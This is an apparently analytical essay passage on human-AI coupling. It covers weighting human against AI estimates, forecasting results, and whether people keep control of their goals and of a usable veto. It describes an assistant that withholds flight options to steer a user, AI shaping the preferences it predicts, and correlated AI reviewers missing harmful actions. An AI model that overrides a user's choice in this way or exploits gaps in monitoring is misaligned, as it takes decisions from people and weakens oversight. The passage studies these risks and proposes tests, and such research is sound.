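Statistics offers a way to calculate how much a less accurate partner should count. Suppose a woman and an AI each estimate how long a roof repair will take. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance (the average squared error). Her weight is then

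human weight = AI's error variance / (human's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the two variances are equal, her weight is 50%. When the AI's variance falls to one ninth of hers, so that its typical error is a third as large, her weight becomes (1/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 10%. If she says 20 days and the AI says 12, the best estimate moves from 16 days to 12.8. Her own estimates are as good as before, and her weight has fallen only because the AI's have improved. If she insisted on more weight, the combined estimate of when the roof will be finished would be less accurate on average.

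Consulting her still reduces the typical error, but only by about 5% compared with using the AI alone. A firm that has to wait an hour for her opinion may decide that this improvement isn't worth the delay, and her share of the estimate will then drop from 10% to zero.

The best weight to give her estimate also depends on whether her errors are independent of the AI's. Their errors will be correlated if she read the AI's answer before giving her own, or if both learned from the same sources. If the AI's typical error is a third of hers, a correlation of one third is enough to reduce that weight to zero. A person who works closely with an AI all day may therefore add less to its estimates than one who works alone. This is a problem for those who want to preserve human influence through closer coupling.

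Forecasting shows how quickly the weights can change. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025. These scores are not error variances, so they don't give exact weights. But two teams that score about the same and make independent errors should get roughly equal weight, and based on the spring 2025 scores, the bots would have deserved much less. If the bots keep improving and people don't, the humans' share of the weight will keep falling.

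### Why goals are different, and where the difference blurs

Forecasters can be ranked because events eventually show who was right. When a woman decides whether to spend her savings on a new roof or a year in Portugal, no later measurement can show how far off her preference was, so the formula has no error variance to use. Even perfect predictions of what both would cost don't determine which she ought to want. She could give her own judgment a weight of only 10% on every factual question and still make the whole decision herself.

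In practice her decision rests partly on predictions about herself, such as whether she would be lonely in Portugal. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge how future events will make them feel. An AI with records of thousands of similar people might predict her satisfaction better than she can. If the AI's error variance were one ninth of hers, the formula would give her own expectation of enjoying Portugal a weight of 10%.

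If an assistant predicts that a user would be happier at home than on a trip, she can use the prediction as advice. But if the assistant acts on it, for instance by no longer showing her flights, the prediction replaces her choice. Even if the prediction is right, she may want to go because she promised a friend or would think less of herself for staying. An assistant that treats her predicted satisfaction as her goal has decided for her that happiness outweighs those reasons.

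Predictions can also help bring about what they predict. If an assistant expects its user to want quiet holidays and mostly suggests those, she will probably take more of them, and its predictions will become more accurate. Accuracy would also rise if the assistant had come to know her better. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by having the AI keep its predictions secret for some users and act on them for others. If the predictions come true more often for the second group, the AI is partly shaping the wishes it predicts.

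### Whether goals stay with the person

Musk, Buterin and the cyborgism writers all assume that people can let AI work out how to achieve goals while still choosing the goals themselves. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that means and goals stay separate, since AI already influences what people create by suggesting phrases and ideas. The experiments with writing assistants give some support to this doubt, but those assistants had a hidden slant, and nobody followed the writers for long.

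A longer experiment could randomly give people one of two capable assistants from different companies and follow them for a year. If both groups got better at what they already wanted to do, and their plans still differed from person to person as much as before, people would have kept control of their goals. If plans shifted in a different direction in each group, the assistants would have changed them. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each generation of models, because the argument is about what happens as AI improves. If the effect on people's plans stayed small while the models became much stronger, that would be strong evidence for the supporters of coupling.

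### Whether competition punishes checking

In some trades, Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about firms follows from arithmetic. If an AI can make a decision every tenth of a second and a person needs ten seconds to check one, a firm that checks every decision makes one in the time a rival that checks none makes a hundred. But a firm can check a sample of decisions, or have people set the rules in advance, as a shopkeeper sets prices without approving each sale. Customers may also pay for checking, and the law can require it of every competitor, as it does in aviation. Wiblin calls it "a heavy lift" to insist that AI always work with a human. That is probably true worldwide, but less so within one regulated industry.

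Competition can reward firms that don't check their AI's work, even when checking is wise. Suppose these firms grow 5% a year faster than careful rivals, but each runs a 2% risk every year of a ruinous mistake. After ten years, about 18% of them have failed, but the survivors have grown enough that the group's total size relative to the careful firms is a third larger than at the start. If the mistakes also harm outsiders, that harm won't appear in the firms' accounts.

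In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. A rise in either would show that firms are delegating, but they might be doing so because it works well and they can still stop. Comparing firms in the same trade over many years would be better evidence. If firms with thorough human review kept losing customers and investors, even after counting rivals that failed, Kulveit and colleagues would be right about the competitive pressure in that trade. If those firms kept their market share, or if lower insurance premiums covered the cost of review, the pressure would be weaker than the paper assumes.

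### Whether the veto stays usable

People who already approve most of what an agent proposes will probably not check more carefully when it works faster and makes fewer mistakes. Buterin's independent model could do some of the checking. If two reviewing programs each miss one harmful action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. If they were trained on the same data and tend to miss the same actions, both may miss as many as one in ten. Buterin complains that developers build most models from similar data, which makes the higher figure more likely.

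Researchers can measure whether people still use a veto well by planting harmful actions in an agent's work, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and repeating the test as agents improve. If people refused harmful actions at a steady or rising rate, and refused few harmless ones, that would support the case for coupling, especially if they reviewed the work with tools they could check for themselves. A falling refusal rate for harmful actions would support the view that the human becomes a formality.

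A veto also requires that people can tolerate the consequences of using it. Patients rarely switch off a brain stimulator, because their symptoms come back, and an organisation may come to depend on AI in the same way. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI systems for a day, after suitable precautions, and recording which work the staff can still do. If the staff can do less in each yearly test, the managers' power to stop the AI is shrinking, even if their contract still lets them cancel at a month's notice.
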